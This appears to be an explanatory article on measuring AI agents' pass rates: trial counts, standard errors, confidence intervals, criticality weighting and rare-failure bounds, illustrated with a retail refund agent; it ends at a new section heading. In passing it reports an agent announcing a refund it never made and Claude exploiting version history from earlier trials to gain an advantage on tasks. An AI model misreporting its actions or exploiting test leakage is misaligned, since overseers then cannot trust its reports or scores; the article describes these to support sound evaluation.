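# How many trials it takes to measure an AI agent's pass rate, and how to divide them between critical and peripheral scenarios

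## What does an agent's pass rate measure?

An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools, such as an order database or a payment system, that let it carry out jobs in several steps. Developers test agents by giving them jobs with a known correct result and counting the successes. The share of successful attempts is the agent's pass rate. An agent can succeed at a job on one attempt and fail at it on the next, so the share a developer observes is an estimate, and another round of attempts would produce a somewhat different number. The estimate's likely error depends on the number of attempts, the jobs in the test, and what the developer wants to conclude from it.

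### The parts of a test

A retail chain might run a customer-service agent that issues refunds, changes orders that have not yet shipped, and answers questions about opening hours. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) covers the launch of one such product by Amazon's cloud business. Each of the agent's three kinds of work is a *scenario*, and the test suite includes several tasks for each.

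A *task* is one test case with a fixed starting state and fixed success criteria. For example, *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test set for general-purpose agents, includes a task in which a customer wants returns, an exchange and refunds for five items from a single order. The agent passes if it authorises returns for exactly the eligible items, exchanges the right item for the right variant, refunds exactly the refundable items at the correct amounts, and replies to the customer.

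A *trial* is one attempt by the agent at one task. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also uses "task" and "trial" this way. But *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) calls a task an "instance" and a trial a "sample", and reserves "scenario" for a whole line of business, such as retail.

The *grader* decides whether a trial passed. It is usually code, sometimes a language model with a list of criteria, and sometimes a person. For the refund task in Anthropic's guide, code checks that the ticket is marked "resolved" and the refund "processed", that the agent verified the customer's identity, and that the amount was no more than 100. A language model judges whether the agent explained the resolution clearly. Checking the database matters because an agent can announce a refund that it never made. Some graders award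 partial credit. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for Thinkingbox, its benchmark of business tasks. A trial passes only if every check holds, including checks that the agent left unrelated records alone.

Statistics about trials assume that the grader's verdicts are correct. If some are wrong, running more trials makes the measured pass rate more precise but doesn't correct the error. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader rejected the answer 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991. The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed the faults in the test and gave the model less restrictive software to work in.

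A *release* is one fixed combination of an agent's model, prompt, tools and settings. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim needs measurements of the exact configuration in use, and that after changing a prompt, policy, model or tool, the developer must retest whatever the change affects. So if the retail chain adds a sentence to the refund instructions, it creates a new release, and the old pass rate is evidence about the previous release, which no longer serves customers.

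### A trial as a random draw

The same release can pass a task in one trial and fail it in another because its language model generates text partly at random. The agent may therefore call a different tool or ask the customer a different question. The simulated customer, often a second language model, varies too. A small difference early in the conversation can change the rest of it.

The standard approach is to assume that each task has, for a given release, a fixed probability p that a trial passes, so each trial is like the toss of a biased coin. Developers can't observe p directly, so they estimate it from the share of trials that pass. People call both numbers the "pass rate". Where the difference matters, p is the *true* pass rate and the share of passes is the *observed* pass rate.

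Suppose an agent's true pass rate on a refund task is 0.9, where a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. The *expected value* of a trial is the average score over a very long run of trials, here 0.9. The *variance* is the average squared distance between a trial's score and the expected value. Over a long run, nine trials in ten score 0.1 above the expected value and one in ten scores 0.9 below it, so the variance is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. A task that the agent always passes or always fails has a variance of zero.

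If the team now runs 100 trials, it might see 90 passes, or 87, or 94. If it repeated the batch many times, the observed pass rates would cluster around 0.9. Their typical distance from 0.9 is the *standard error*, which here is 0.03, or three percentage points.

A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated from the standard error. When there are reasonably many passes and failures, it usually extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed pass rate, so a team that saw 90 passes in 100 trials would report a range of about 84% to 96%. The 95% is roughly the share of intervals that would contain the true pass rate if many teams each ran their own 100 trials and computed an interval this way. A team cannot tell whether its own interval contains the true rate.

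All of this relies on the trials being *independent*, meaning that the result of one trial doesn't change the chance of passing the next. If the test software fails to reset the order database, the first trial refunds the order and the second starts with an order that has already been refunded. The 100 trials then no longer provide 100 separate pieces of evidence. Anthropic describes a subtler case in which Claude gained an advantage on some tasks by reading the version history from earlier trials. Many trials can also fail together when the test machine runs short of memory. Li and colleagues guard against this dependence by restoring the starting state before every attempt and giving each attempt its own tool session.

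### The tasks in the suite and the tasks outside it

An agent has a different true pass rate on each task in a suite. The *fixed-suite pass rate* is the average of those rates. The *population pass rate* is the average over the wider set of tasks that the suite is meant to represent, such as all the refund requests that customers will send next year. One observed score can estimate either, but the margin of error depends on which one the team wants to estimate.

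*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3, formalizes this distinction. It defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on a fixed set of test questions, and *generalized accuracy* as performance on all potential questions similar to those. Its evidence comes from 22 language models on three question-answering benchmarks, not from agents, but the distinction applies to agents too, with tasks in place of questions.

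In *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they also account for the choice of questions. Two models' scores can therefore differ by more than sampling error would explain on the benchmark, even though the same data don't show which model is better at questions of that kind. According to the summary, the common shortcut of dividing the spread of results across questions by the square root of the number of questions gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but a needlessly wide one for benchmark accuracy.

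A suite of two tasks shows why the choice of tasks matters. Milletarì and Kundu imagine a population where the agent passes a hard task with probability 0.2 and an easy one with probability 0.8, and the hard task comes up three times out of four. The population pass rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. Suppose the hard requests are refunds for several items, the easy ones are refunds for a single item, and the team builds its suite by picking two requests at random.

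| Tasks in the suite | Chance of drawing this suite | Fixed-suite pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two hard | 56.25% | 0.2 |
| One hard, one easy | 37.5% | 0.5 |
| Two easy | 6.25% | 0.8 |

Suppose the team draws one of each and runs both a million times. The observed pass rate settles at 0.5, so the team knows the fixed-suite pass rate almost exactly. The population pass rate is still 0.35, and the team can't learn that from the two million results. No suite of two tasks from this population has a pass rate of 0.35, however many times the team runs it. The team has to draw more tasks to estimate the population pass rate more closely.

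Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 20 times on each of their 507 tasks, and it passed 66.5% of the 10,140 trials. They report a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, which includes the variation from task to task and so applies to the population pass rate. The standard error for the fixed-suite pass rate leaves out that variation and is less than half a point.

Which pass rate a team needs depends on the decision it is making. The fixed-suite pass rate is enough to check whether a new release still handles the 40 refund tasks that the last one handled. But the team needs the population pass rate to decide whether the agent may issue refunds to the public, and then the suite has to resemble a random sample of customers' requests, which many suites do not. Anthropic advises teams to build their first tasks from real failures, bug trackers and support queues. That is a sensible way to find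 faults, but the resulting suite is probably harder than typical requests, and if so its score will understate the population pass rate. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

In *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems*, Poore and Trammell (1999) define the population for software as all possible uses of the system, including rare and exceptional ones, with each use represented according to how often it occurs.

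### Criticality

If most of the retail chain's customers ask about opening hours, weighting by frequency makes opening hours dominate the overall pass rate, and refunds barely affect it. *Criticality* is a separate judgement of how much harm a failure in a scenario would do. Refunds are critical because a wrong one costs the company or the customer money. Order changes are important because a mistake can send a parcel to the wrong address. Opening hours are peripheral because a wrong answer usually causes only a wasted trip.

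Safety engineers have long kept consequence and likelihood apart. Under the US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, which AcqNotes' *Risk & Safety Management* outlines, an assessor gives each hazard a severity category based on the potential for death or injury, environmental impact or monetary loss. The assessor records a probability level separately. Some invented figures for the retail chain show how far the two can diverge:

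| Scenario | Requests per 1,000 | Failure rate | Failures | Loss per failure | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds (critical) | 100 | 2% | 2 | 200 | 400 |
| Order changes (important) | 300 | 4% | 12 | 20 | 240 |
| Opening hours (peripheral) | 600 | 5% | 30 | 1 | 30 |

Refunds are the rarest request and the least likely to fail, yet they account for more than half of the loss. If the failure rate on refunds rose from 2% to 10%, the overall pass rate would fall only from 95.6% to 94.8%, but the loss from refunds would grow fivefold.

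Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that average success rates don't distinguish harmless formatting errors from catastrophic actions such as deleting files. They calculate risk as the probability that an agent violates a constraint, multiplied by the expected severity of the violation. They leave this figure out of their overall reliability score because, they argue, averaging would obscure an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time but does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

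Frequency of use still matters for planning tests, but it can mislead on its own. In *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, Williams and Musa (2014) describe a program with two operations, one of which makes up 90% of use. Each operation contains ten faults, and a tester has ten hours and needs one hour per fault. Splitting the time equally leaves five faults in each operation, an average of 5 when weighted by use. Spending nine hours on the common operation and one on the rare one lowers that average to 1.8. This is an improvement if a fault does equal harm wherever it occurs, but it leaves nine faults in the rare operation, which might be the one that issues refunds. The tutorial therefore treats criticality as a further input to test planning. Poore and Trammell, who argue for testing by frequency, also say that critical but rarely used features need special attention.

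A team should decide how critical each scenario is before it runs any trials. Otherwise, if the agent passes every refund trial, the team may take that as a reason to call refunds less critical, even though a wrong refund would still cost just as much.

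## How many trials does a given precision take?

If an agent's true pass rate is 90%, the pass rate measured over 100 trials has a standard error of three percentage points. This figure comes from a short formula, which a team can rearrange to find how many trials it needs for the precision it wants.

### The standard error of a pass rate

A single trial scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is p. A pass lies 1 − p above that value and a failure lies p below it. The variance of one trial is therefore

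p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p) × [(1 − p) + p] = p(1 − p).

When trials are independent, the variance of their total score is the sum of their variances. For example, if the scores of two trials differ from p by D₁ and D₂, their total differs from its mean, 2p, by D₁ + D₂. The square of that difference is (D₁ + D₂)² = D₁² + D₂² + 2D₁D₂. Because the trials are independent, D₁D₂ averages zero over many repetitions, so only the two variances remain. Each trial has variance p(1 − p), so the number of passes in n trials has variance np(1 − p).

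The observed pass rate is the number of passes divided by n. Dividing by n makes every distance n times smaller and every squared distance n² times smaller, which leaves a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.9 and n = 100, it is √(0.09/100) = 0.03, the three points above.

In practice, a team substitutes the observed pass rate for the true p. *Estimating Instrument Performance* (Lu, 2020) uses the formula to assess instruments such as radiation detectors. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies it to HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If a model solves half of them, its pass rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

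The formula applies only to pass/fail grades. If the grader awards partial credit, scores usually lie closer together than zeros and ones would, so the formula overstates the error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models had applied the formula to partial-credit scores, and recommends calculating the variance from the scores themselves.

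### When the formula applies

The derivation assumes n independent trials with the same pass rate. A team that runs one task n times meets this condition, but its result estimates the pass rate for that task only.

A team also meets this condition by drawing n tasks at random and running each once, even though the tasks differ in difficulty. In Milletarì and Kundu's mix of hard and easy tasks, for example, every trial on a randomly drawn task has the same 0.35 probability of passing. The variance of each trial, 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, already includes the variation from drawing a hard or an easy task. The result is an estimate of the population pass rate. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's paper, describes such tasks as draws from a "question universe".

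The condition fails when a team runs 20 tasks five times each and enters n = 100. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites a study of code-writing models in which an interval calculated this way was about twice the correct width for the fixed set of problems and about half the correct width for new ones.

The simple standard-error calculation also fails when tasks are closely related. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, asks many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of them wrong. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error was three times as large as under the simple calculation. Ten refund tasks built around the same order could have the same problem.

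The formula does not require a deterministic grader, although *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) adds one to the list of assumptions. If a language model does the grading and its verdicts vary at random, the formula still holds as long as the verdicts are independent from trial to trial. But p is then the probability that the agent's attempt and the grader's verdict together produce a pass.

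### From precision to a number of trials

The half-width of a 95% interval, h, is 1.96 standard errors. So h = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), and squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/h².

Here h is a proportion, so five points is 0.05. The table lists the results, rounded up to a whole trial.

| Half-width | Trials if p = 0.5 | Trials if p = 0.8 | Trials if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
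| 10 points | 97 | 62 | 35 |
| 5 points | 385 | 246 | 139 |
| 2 points | 2,401 | 1,537 | 865 |
| 1 point | 9,604 | 6,147 | 3,458 |

Because h is squared, halving the error takes four times as many trials, a relationship statisticians call the square-root law. Each early trial therefore reduces the error more than each later one. At p = 0.5, going from a half-width of 10 points to 5 takes 288 more trials, while going from 2 points to 1 takes 7,203 more.

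*AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes a method for testing agents, has an example where the extra trials change the verdict. The agent must have a pass rate of at least 85%. It passes 45 of 50 trials, and the interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the team can't yet say whether it meets the requirement. With 180 passes in 200 trials the observed rate is still 90%, but the interval is half as wide, about 85% to 93%. Its lower end is now just above the threshold, and the agent qualifies. (*AgentAssay* uses a slightly different interval, known as Wilson's, but the square-root law applies to it in nearly the same way.)

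The same law shows how much larger the sample must be when tasks are related. In *Sample size determination in health studies*, a manual for the World Health Organization, Lwanga and Lemeshow (1991) tell survey planners who sample people in groups to multiply the sample size by a "design effect", and use 2 as an example. On DROP the standard error tripled, so the design effect is about nine.

A team can also save trials by accepting less confidence. For a 90% interval, 1.645 replaces 1.96 in the formula and the number of trials falls by about 30%. In one of Lwanga and Lemeshow's examples, a survey of tuberculosis in children, the sample drops from 246 to 173. But about one interval in ten will then miss the true rate, instead of one in twenty.

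Real agent tests are often less precise than a reader might guess from their size. Milletarì and Kundu compared two versions of a language model in five lines of business, with about 100 tasks in each. Although they ran each task repeatedly, the standard errors for each line of business were still 3 to 4 points, which means half-widths of 6 to 8 points.

### Choosing a value of p in advance

The formula is somewhat circular, because the team has to put in a value for p to plan the test that will estimate p.

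The safe pass rate to plan with is 0.5, because the variance p(1 − p) = 0.25 − (p − 0.5)² is largest there. A team that plans with 0.5 will get a half-width no wider than it asked for, whatever the true pass rate is. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), a study of the values that language models choose, used 0.5. It needed 43 observations of each value for a half-width of 15 points, and because each value appeared in four questions out of ten, it used 107 questions.

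Planning with 0.5 wastes little if the true rate is between 0.3 and 0.7, because the variance there is at least 0.21. It wastes more if the agent has a high pass rate. At a pass rate of 90%, a half-width of 5 points takes 139 trials, but a team that planned with 0.5 would run 385.

A pilot test can recover much of the difference. Suppose the agent passes 36 of 40 pilot trials, or 90%. Planning with 90% would be optimistic, since the pilot's 95% interval runs from about 81% to 99%. When the rate could lie anywhere in a range, Lwanga and Lemeshow advise planning with the value closest to 50%. Here that is 81%, which gives about 240 trials. This saves about 145 trials compared with the safe choice of 50%, more than three times the number used in the pilot. The previous release's pass rate can serve the same purpose if the agent hasn't changed much, because a planning value only has to be roughly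 right.

### Sixteen passes in twenty trials

Suppose the retail chain tries its agent 20 times on a refund task and it passes 16 times.

The observed pass rate is 16/20 = 0.8. The estimated variance of one trial is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and dividing by 20 gives 0.008. The square root is 0.089, so the standard error is 8.9 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a half-width of 17.5 points, so the approximate 95% interval runs from 62% to 98%.

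That range means the agent could be getting from one in forty to more than a third of these refunds wrong, so the team has ruled out little besides a terrible agent.

An agent with a true pass rate of 90% would pass 16 or fewer of 20 trials about 13% of the time, according to Lu's figures for a batch of 20 tests. An agent with a true pass rate of 70% would pass 16 or more about 24% of the time, so a score of 16 would not be unusual for either. The interval is also rough for only 20 trials, and Lu prefers other methods for samples of 40 or fewer.

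Anthropic calls 20 to 50 simple tasks "a great start" for a new agent, on the grounds that early changes tend to have large effects. One trial on each of 50 tasks gives a half-width of at most 14 points. That is precise enough to detect a large improvement, but Anthropic notes that more mature agents may need larger suites.

### Absolute and relative precision

The half-widths so far are *absolute*, meaning they are in percentage points. *Relative* precision is the error as a share of the quantity being estimated. Lwanga and Lemeshow illustrate the difference with a survey of childhood vaccination where the true rate is about 50%. Estimating it to within 10 percentage points, from 40% to 60%, takes 96 children. Estimating it to within 10% of its value, from 45% to 55%, takes 384 (both figures are rounded down).

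For a good agent, the distinction matters most when the team looks at failures. Raising the pass rate on refunds from 98% to 99% is a small change, but it halves the failure rate. In the retail chain's invented figures, failed refunds cost 400 per 1,000 customer requests when 2% of refunds fail, and would cost 200 if 1% failed.

Write f for the failure rate, 1 − p. Its standard error is the same as that of the pass rate, because p(1 − p) = f(1 − f). Dividing by f gives the relative error:

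√(f(1 − f)/n)/f = √((1 − f)/(nf)) ≈ 1/√(nf) when f is small.

The product nf is the expected number of failures. With a failure rate of 1% and 400 trials, that is four. The standard error is half a percentage point, which is small relative to the 99% pass rate but half as large as the failure rate.

The number of trials for a relative half-width r is n = 1.96² × (1 − f)/(f × r²). Asking for 20% of the failure rate, so r = 0.2, produces a very different plan from asking for one percentage point:

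| True failure rate | Trials for ±1 point | Trials for ±20% of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,604 | 97 |
| 10% | 3,458 | 865 |
| 5% | 1,825 | 1,825 |
| 2% | 753 | 4,706 |
| 1% | 381 | 9,508 |

As failures become rarer, meeting the absolute target takes fewer trials and meeting the relative one takes more. *The methodology of population surveys of headache prevalence, burden and cost* warns survey planners of the same pattern with rare conditions. The 381 trials in the bottom row would achieve little, since they would give an interval for the failure rate of roughly zero to 2%.

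For relative precision, the cautious planning value is the lowest failure rate that the team considers plausible, not p = 0.5. Naing, Bin Nordin and colleagues (2022), in *Sample size calculation for prevalence studies using Scalex and ScalaR calculators*, discourage planners from defaulting to p = 0.5. They recommend that when the expected rate is below 10%, even a small study should have a half-width no larger than half of that rate. When the expected rate is above 90%, they apply the same rule to the remainder, which for a pass rate is the expected failure rate. For an agent expected to pass 99% of the time, the half-width would be half a point and the test would take 1,522 trials. A team that assumed p = 0.5 and accepted a half-width of 5 points would run only 385.

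*Development of One Health-based community surveillance system to study zoonotic diseases*, a 2026 plan for a health study, uses a pilot to set its sample size. The researchers tested blood from 90 villagers and found the rarest of their three target diseases in 7.8%. Estimating that rate with a half-width of 5 points would have required 111 people, but the interval would have run from about 3% to 13%. They instead chose a half-width equal to 20% of the rate, which required 1,124 people.

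For rare failures, the number of failures is a better guide to precision than the number of trials. A hundred failures give a relative standard error of about 10%, and four give about 50%, whether they came from 400 trials or 4,000.

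## What can a few trials show when nearly all of them pass?

The usual 95% interval for a pass rate, the *Wald interval*, is least reliable when an agent passes nearly all of its trials, which is the result teams hope for before a launch.

### How the Wald interval fails

Suppose the retail chain's agent passes 18 of 20 refund trials. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/20), or 6.7 points, so the interval runs from 77% to 103%, which is above the highest possible pass rate. If the agent passes all 20, the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0/20) = 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, as if 20 trials had proved that the agent never fails.

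Both faults arise because the formula needs the true pass rate and the team substitutes the observed one. The variance p(1 − p) falls quickly near 100%, from 0.09 at a pass rate of 90% to 0.0475 at 95% and zero at 100%. A lucky batch of trials therefore makes the agent look better and the measurement look more precise.

With 20 trials, one, two or three failures push the upper end of the Wald interval past 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) give a real example in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the mathematical basis of the Wald interval.) The example is a 20-question test from the software company LangChain, in which agents spell out strings of letters with 26 tools, one for each letter. Some of the Wald intervals ran outside the range from 0 to 100%, and others had no width.

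Running more trials doesn't always make the Wald interval more reliable. An interval's *coverage* is the share of repeated tests in which it contains the true rate. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the Wald interval's coverage exactly and found that it rises and falls erratically as trials are added. For a failure rate of 0.5%, coverage is 94.5% with 591 trials and 79.2% with 592.

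The jump happens because failures come in whole numbers. With 591 trials, the interval for a single failure just reaches 0.5%, but with 592 it stops just short. In about 15% of such tests, the agent fails exactly once, so coverage drops by about 15 points. It then recovers slowly and drops again at 954 trials.

### Three better intervals

The *Wilson interval*, which dates from 1927, contains every true pass rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error comes from p itself. Write p̂ for the observed pass rate and z for 1.96. The two ends of the interval are the solutions of (p̂ − p)² = z² × p(1 − p)/n, a quadratic equation in p:

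[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For 18 passes in 20, z²/n is 0.192. The centre of the interval is (0.9 + 0.096)/1.192 = 0.836, and the half-width is 1.96 × √(0.0045 + 0.0024)/1.192 = 0.137, so the interval runs from 69.9% to 97.2%. It extends much further below 90% than above it because the standard error depends on the true rate. The standard error would be 10.3 points at a true rate of 69.9%, but only 3.7 points at 97.2%.

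The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses the exact probability of each number of passes instead of a standard error. For 18 passes in 20 trials, its lower end is the pass rate at which 18 or more passes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the pass rate at which 18 or fewer would have that probability. Lu works out the interval for 2 successes in 20, and swapping passes and failures gives 68.3% to 98.8% for 18 passes.

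A *Bayesian* interval starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each pass rate is before the test. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. After 18 passes and 2 failures, the prior Beta(*a*, *b*) becomes Beta(*a* + 18, *b* + 2), so the prior has the same effect as having already seen *a* passes and *b* failures. Cutting off 2.5% of the updated distribution at each end leaves a 95% *credible interval*. If the prior is right, the true pass rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval. People often misread confidence intervals in the same way.

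Three priors are common. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all pass rates as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, and Beta(2, 2) gives more weight to the middle.

| Interval (95%) | 18 passes in 20 | 20 passes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 76.9% to 103.1% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 69.9% to 97.2% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 68.3% to 98.8% | 83.2% to 100% |
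| Bayesian, uniform prior | 69.6% to 97.0% | 83.9% to 99.9% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 71.6% to 97.9% | 88.3% to 100% |
| Bayesian, Beta(2, 2) prior | 66.4% to 95.0% | 78.1% to 98.9% |

The choice of prior matters more when every trial passes. After 20 passes in 20 trials, the 95% Jeffreys interval starts at 88.3%, which is too optimistic. It excludes a true pass rate of 88%, yet an agent with that rate would pass all 20 trials about 8% of the time, and a two-sided 95% interval should exclude only rates that would produce such a result at most 2.5% of the time. Brown and colleagues suggest replacing the Jeffreys lower limit with the Clopper-Pearson limit in this case, which is 83.2%.

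### How often each interval contains the true rate

Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods on simulated tests, where they knew the true pass rate. They drew 100 pass rates at random between 0 and 100%. For each one they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 trials), 80,000 sets in all. They then calculated each method's interval for every set and counted how many of the intervals contained the true rate.

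The *bootstrap*, a popular method, repeatedly draws new samples at random from the observed trials and uses the range containing the middle 95% of their pass rates as its interval. If every observed trial passed, every new sample contains only passes, so the interval has no width.

With few trials, the Wald and bootstrap intervals contained the true pass rate much less often than their target. Even with 100 trials, the 95% Wald interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior stayed close to the target at all four sample sizes, while the Clopper-Pearson interval exceeded it.

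Much of the Wald interval's shortfall comes from sets of trials that all pass or all fail. The interval for such a set has zero width and misses the true rate. If all pass rates are equally likely, then every number of passes from 0 to n is equally likely in a set of n trials, so a fraction 2/(n + 1) of sets will be all passes or all failures. That is half of the sets with 3 trials, 18% of those with 10 and 2% of those with 100.

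Bowyer and colleagues advise using Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one for small tests. They accept that the Wald interval works with thousands of trials but decline to name a safe minimum. The alternatives do no worse on large tests and take a fraction of a second to compute, so a team has little reason to look for that minimum.

Arawjo (2026) ran a similar comparison in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* to choose the default methods for evalstats, a software package for analysing AI tests. The simulations used 12 true pass rates between 2% and 98%, with 2,000 sets of results for each combination of pass rate and sample size. The table gives the coverage with 15 trials, the lowest coverage for any combination, and the average width over all sample sizes.

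| Interval (95%) | Coverage, 15 trials | Lowest coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 69.1% | 16.6% | 18.2 points |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 16.6% | 18.3 points |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 90.8% | 20.9 points |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 96.3% | 89.0% | 20.2 points |
| Clopper-Pearson | 98.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 points |

The very low figures come from agents that almost always pass or almost always fail. An agent with a true pass rate of 98% passes all 15 trials about 74% of the time, and whenever it does, the Wald and bootstrap intervals exclude the true rate.

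The 69% figure therefore depends on the mix of agents. Seven of the 12 simulated pass rates were at most 10% or at least 90%. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the score on the whole benchmark as the true rate. With 15 results per sample, the bootstrap's coverage rose to 85.5%, while Wilson's was 96.1%. But an agent that is about to be released probably has a high pass rate, so the simulated figure may be more relevant to it.

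### Guaranteed coverage or a shorter interval

Clopper-Pearson is the only one of these methods that guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true pass rate is, but its intervals are wider.

Suppose an agent's true pass rate is 95% and a team runs 20 trials. According to Lu's table of probabilities, the agent passes 16 or fewer about 1.6% of the time and 17 or fewer about 7.5% of the time. The interval for 17 passes must either include 95% or exclude it, so neither Clopper-Pearson nor Wilson can miss the true rate exactly 5% of the time. Clopper-Pearson's interval includes 95% and misses about 1.6% of the time, while Wilson's stops at 94.8% and misses about 7.5% of the time. Across different pass rates, Clopper-Pearson never misses more than 5% of the time, while Wilson misses sometimes more and sometimes less than that, and the differences roughly cancel out.

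Brown and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and recommend it only to people who must have its coverage guarantee. For 40 trials or fewer, they prefer the Wilson or Jeffreys interval. In Arawjo's simulations, Clopper-Pearson intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson's on average. By the square-root law, a team using Clopper-Pearson would need roughly 20% more trials to get intervals as narrow as Wilson's.

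The argument for the guarantee is that a team has one agent with one pass rate, and Wilson's interval may do badly at that rate even though its average coverage across many possible rates is good. Brown and colleagues found that Wilson's coverage drops to about 84% when the true failure rate is just under 0.18 divided by the number of trials, which is about 0.9% for 20 trials. An agent with that failure rate fails at least once in about 16% of 20-trial tests, and Wilson's interval for the failure rate then starts just above the true rate. This error makes the agent look worse than it is, so it might delay a good release but would not lead a team to approve a bad one.

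Wilson's interval seems the better choice for tracking many scenarios from week to week, since its shorter intervals save trials and it does little harm if one occasionally misses the true pass rate. Clopper-Pearson makes more sense when a single result decides whether an agent may issue refunds.

However, the guarantee covers only independent trials. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated groups of related questions, like those in DROP. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. Switching from Wald to Wilson or Clopper-Pearson does not correct for the grouping.

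### When every trial passes

When every trial in a batch passes, the team mainly wants to know how high the failure rate could still be, which they can calculate with one line of algebra.

If the true failure rate is f, each trial passes with probability 1 − f, and n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The higher f is, the less likely a clean batch becomes. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that probability has fallen to 5%. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for f gives

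f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so taking logarithms of both sides gives nf ≈ −ln(0.05) = 2.996, or f ≈ 3/n. This approximation is called the *rule of three*. It is always slightly higher than the exact bound, so it is conservative.

| Clean trials | Exact upper bound on the failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 16 | 17.1% | 18.8% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
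| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |

If all 16 refund trials pass, the failure rate could still be as high as 17%. With the figures invented for the retail chain, a rise from 2% to 17% would increase the loss from 400 to 3,400 per 1,000 customer requests.

This bound is *one-sided*, meaning the whole 5% risk of error is that the agent is worse than the team thinks. A two-sided interval allows only 2.5% on each side, so after 16 clean trials the Clopper-Pearson interval for the failure rate extends to 20.6%.

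To find how many clean trials would rule out a given failure rate, solve the same equation for n:

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − f).

Ruling out a failure rate of 10%, for example, takes 29 clean trials (28.4, rounded up).

A single failure weakens the result considerably. Lu's approximation extends the rule of three to cases with a few failures. If failures are a small share of the n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n for one failure, 6.3/n for two and 7.8/n for three. One failure in 100 trials therefore gives a bound of about 4.7%, and the team would need about 158 trials with only one failure to bring it back to 3%.

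The team also has to count every trial. An agent with a failure rate of 17% has about a 5% chance of passing 16 trials in a row. If the team discards any batch with a failure and runs up to five batches, the chance of getting a clean one rises to about 23%, so the clean batch alone would look much more convincing than it is.

### What a prior adds and when it misleads

A uniform prior barely changes the bound. It has the same effect as one extra clean trial, so the bound after 16 clean trials is 16.2% instead of 17.1%.

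A prior based on past results can lower the upper bound on the failure rate much more. Suppose the previous release passed about 95% of its refund trials, and the team counts this as 19 passes and one failure by using the prior Beta(19, 1). After 16 clean trials, the upper bound is 8.2%. Without the prior, the team would need 35 clean trials to get the same bound.

But suppose a change to the prompt has damaged the agent, which now fails 25% of the time. In 16 trials it fails four times, the expected number. With the uniform prior, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 46%. With the Beta(19, 1) prior it is 24%, so the team would rule out the true failure rate of 25%.

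Experts disagree about how much to rely on such priors. Lu encourages testers of instruments to use historical results and solid experience where they have them, and to use neutral priors only as a last resort. Bowyer and colleagues use neutral priors throughout, because the knowledge needed to justify a narrower one is usually missing or unreliable. But even a neutral prior can fit the true pass rates poorly. When they generated pass rates clustered around 83% and analysed the results with a uniform prior, the intervals were too wide, although the problem shrank quickly as the number of trials grew.

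For agents, the cautious view seems stronger. A radiation detector changes little from one test to the next, while a new release of an agent may have a different model or prompt. If a team uses a prior from an earlier release, it can repeat the calculation with several priors, as Lu does. In the example, the team would see from the gap between 24% and 46% that the reassuring figure comes mostly from the old release.

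## Is it better to add tasks or to repeat the same ones?

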